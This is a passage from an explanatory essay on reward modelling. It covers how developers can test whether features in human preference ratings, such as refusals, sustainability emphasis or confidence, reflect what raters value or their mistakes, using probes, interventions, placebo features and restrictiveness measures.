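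These checks show that the features describe real differences between answers and that raters' reasons often mention them, but not that raters value those features. In a dataset called Community Alignment, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to win, although 75% of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. Most of the prompts were not about sustainability, so the topic was a distraction, which explains the result better than the raters' politics do. A reward model that learned to penalise an emphasis on sustainability would do so even when a user asked about it. The designer needs a better-defined feature, such as material that does not answer the question.

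On LMArena, a site where users compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. The other answer often contained unsafe material. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and trained a new reward model. Accuracy rose from 8.9% to 46.2% on a safety test where guessing would score 25%, with no clear loss elsewhere. This improvement is a good reason to reverse the labels, but it isn't evidence that the users made a mistake. Many probably wanted the answer they voted for, and the reason for overruling them was that the answer could harm someone.

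### What a reward model contains and what it uses

A developer can also look for a candidate inside a trained reward model. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes the model's activations h, the numbers it computes while processing an answer, and predicts whether the feature is present:

P(feature present) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(w·h + b))]

The developer uses labelled examples to train only w and b, and leaves the reward model unchanged. *Features as Rewards* (2026) explains that if the probe works in new contexts, this is evidence that the activations contain information about the feature.

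The probe has to be simple, because a powerful one could compute the feature from information the model never combined. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows how to control for this. The study looked for plans inside an agent that pushes boxes around a grid, using probes with as few as 160 parameters to predict the agent's future moves. It compared them with probes that received only the raw picture of the grid. If both kinds did equally well, the information could have come from the picture, and the result would be little evidence that the agent was planning.

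A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how researchers failed to recover the position of a board game from a model's activations with linear probes, and how others later succeeded, also with linear probes.

A probe can detect a feature perfectly even if the model doesn't use it. Suppose a reward model's last layer has two activations and its score is 2h₁ + 0h₂. If h₂ records whether an answer mentions a laptop, a probe can detect the mention every time, but changing h₂ never changes the score. To learn whether the model uses a feature, the developer has to intervene on it, either by setting it to zero (ablation) or by strengthening it (steering).

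*SAFER* (2025) strengthened one safety-related feature inside a reward model to five times its normal activity. The preferred answers' scores rose by an average of 1.04 points in 20 pairs of answers about safety and 0.02 points in 20 pairs from ordinary chat. In one safety pair, the preferred answer's score rose from 4.72 to 5.94 while the rejected answer's stayed the same, which multiplies the odds of choosing the preferred answer by about 3.4 under the Bradley–Terry formula. The paper describes this test as preliminary, and 40 pairs are few, but the contrast with ordinary chat is good evidence that the feature affects safety scores in particular. Interventions can also remove an unwanted influence, as when *SteerRM* (2026) set features for text formatting to zero so that a reward model would favour formatted answers less.

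Simpler methods can misidentify what a model uses. Linear attribution, a common shortcut, multiplies each component's output by the weights that produce the final score. *reward-lens* (2026) found that on two production reward models, this did not predict which components mattered when someone intervened on them. Features that predict ratings can mislead in the same way. *ScopeSAE* (2026) selected features that were more active in the helpful answers of HH-RLHF and strengthened them inside a language model. With one standard type of autoencoder, this usually made the answers worse, and the altered answers beat the originals only 26% of the time. With the paper's own method, they won 62.5% of the time.

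Interventions have weaknesses too. *Many Are My Names* (2026) warns that ablation often misses a feature's effect because the network stores the same information in several places, and that steering can push the network into states it would never normally reach. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) checks for general damage by dividing the change in the target feature by the average change in all the others. A ratio near 1 means the intervention has disturbed everything about equally. The audit also found a case where steering seemed to have no effect only because the researchers had pushed the feature in the wrong direction.

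Together, a probe and an intervention can rule out some repairs. If a reward model already represents a candidate feature and its scores depend on that feature, the feature is not missing, and adding it again will not help. If the model represents the feature but its scores do not depend on it, the developer should examine the training ratings, because predicting them may never have required the feature.

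### Placebo features and new people

A designer who tests enough candidate features will find some that fit by chance. With 20 irrelevant features and the usual 5% threshold, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A stricter threshold helps, as does comparing the candidate with a placebo, which is a feature that cannot matter but otherwise resembles the candidate. The random inactive features in the study of raters' reasons and the letters in Medicare plan codes were both placebos.

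Shuffling the real feature is an easy way to make a placebo. In the record of four tables, two laptops can be placed in six ways, and the actual placement matches the residuals best. A random placement would do as well one time in six, so the match is weak evidence even with 100 trips at each table. With ten tables and five laptops, there are 252 possible placements, and a perfect match would be hard to dismiss as luck. A habit that follows laptops would still pass this test, because shuffling also breaks its link with the residuals.

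The designer should also test the candidate on people whose choices were not used to select it, because new choices by the same people may repeat their personal habits. In Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues let the effect of each feature vary between raters. The preference for bulleted lists over paragraphs varied most, with a standard deviation of 0.42 compared with 0.22 for the next feature. Most raters preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Adjusting this feature for each rater slightly improved predictions of their other choices.

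Testing on new people exposes a quirk of one rater but not a mistake that most people share. It can also make a real concern look like a quirk if only a minority has it. The developer should therefore report both the average effect and how it varies between people.

### Comparing the fit with random behaviour

To find out how much of a good fit comes from flexibility alone, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, also fit the model to randomly generated behaviour. In the version published in 2026, Fudenberg and colleagues define

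restrictiveness = model's average error on random behaviour / baseline's average error on the same behaviour

The baseline is a simple rule that any sensible model should beat. A restrictiveness of 0 means the model can fit anything, and 1 means it fits random behaviour no better than the baseline. A second measure, completeness, is the share of the possible improvement over the baseline that the model achieves on real data.

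They applied both measures to prospect theory, a model of how people value gambles. One of its parameters describes how value grows with money, and two describe how people distort probabilities. The real data were the sure amounts that people considered as good as each of 25 lotteries. The random data were invented amounts that stayed within each lottery's prizes and never fell when the prizes or the chance of winning rose. The 2020 version, which averages the error ratio over 100 random datasets, gives these results:

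| Parameters the analyst can adjust | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Value of money only | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| Distortion of probabilities only | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| All three | 0.95 | 0.29 |

With all three parameters, the model is 95% complete on real data, but it is also 71% complete on random data. Adding the value parameter to the other two raises completeness by only 0.04 and lowers restrictiveness by 0.20. The other two, which describe how people distort probabilities, therefore capture a real regularity more efficiently. Many economists would put them in the bias model, but someone could argue that people care about unlikely prizes for their own sake. Completeness and restrictiveness can't be used to decide between these two views.

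The same calculation works for the four tables. The baseline predicts an even split everywhere, error is the squared distance in log-odds, and the random behaviour consists of independent normal draws centred on zero. A model with k independent features then has a restrictiveness of (4 − k)/4.

| Model | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.11 | 0.75 |
| Length and lamp | 0.12 | 0.50 |
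| Length and laptop | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Length and habit at old pillars | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Any four independent features | 1.00 | 0 |

Adding the lamp as a feature makes the model more flexible but hardly improves the fit, so the designer can drop it. Four arbitrary features fit the data perfectly, but they would fit any data equally well. The laptop and the old pillars get identical scores, although one belongs in the reward function and the other in the bias model.

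Bias models need this check as much as reward functions do. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) calculated how much random choice data would fit various models. With three options, 75% of it fits a model that allows for difficulty in comparing them, so a good fit is little evidence for the model. With five options, 11.7% fits. A designer who suspects this kind of error should therefore offer people more options. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026) found that only one of the models of imperfect choice it examined had a fit to real data that passed its check against randomness.

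Testing on held-out data does not replace this comparison. Einsiedler (2026) points out in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* that such tests guard against overfitting but do not distinguish a precise theory from a permissive one, because the analyst has still chosen the parameters to suit the data. She instead takes the parameters from earlier research. Prospect theory then keeps 66% of the completeness it has when fitted, while a rival theory, disappointment aversion, keeps 3%. A designer could similarly estimate the weight given to the laptop from one group of people and test how well it predicts another group's data without refitting.

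### Identical ratings from different reasons

A feature can pass all of these tests and still reflect a mistake. In HH-RLHF, answers that express uncertainty or deflect the question are 14 percentage points less likely to win. Suppose one group of raters prefers confident answers because they like clear advice, while another group takes confidence as a sign of accuracy. Both groups could make the same choices on the same pairs.

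If a developer trains a reward model on each group's ratings, with the same settings and random starting point, the two models will be identical. A probe will find confidence in both, and strengthening it will raise both sets of scores by the same amount. The residuals, placebo tests and restrictiveness scores will also match, because they depend on the same recorded choices. No probe of the reward model can therefore show whether the raters value confidence or are misled by it.

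To separate the groups, the developer could collect new ratings on pairs of equally accurate answers and tell the raters that the accuracy is equal. Raters who like clear advice should still choose the confident answer, while those who were using confidence to judge accuracy should now split about evenly.
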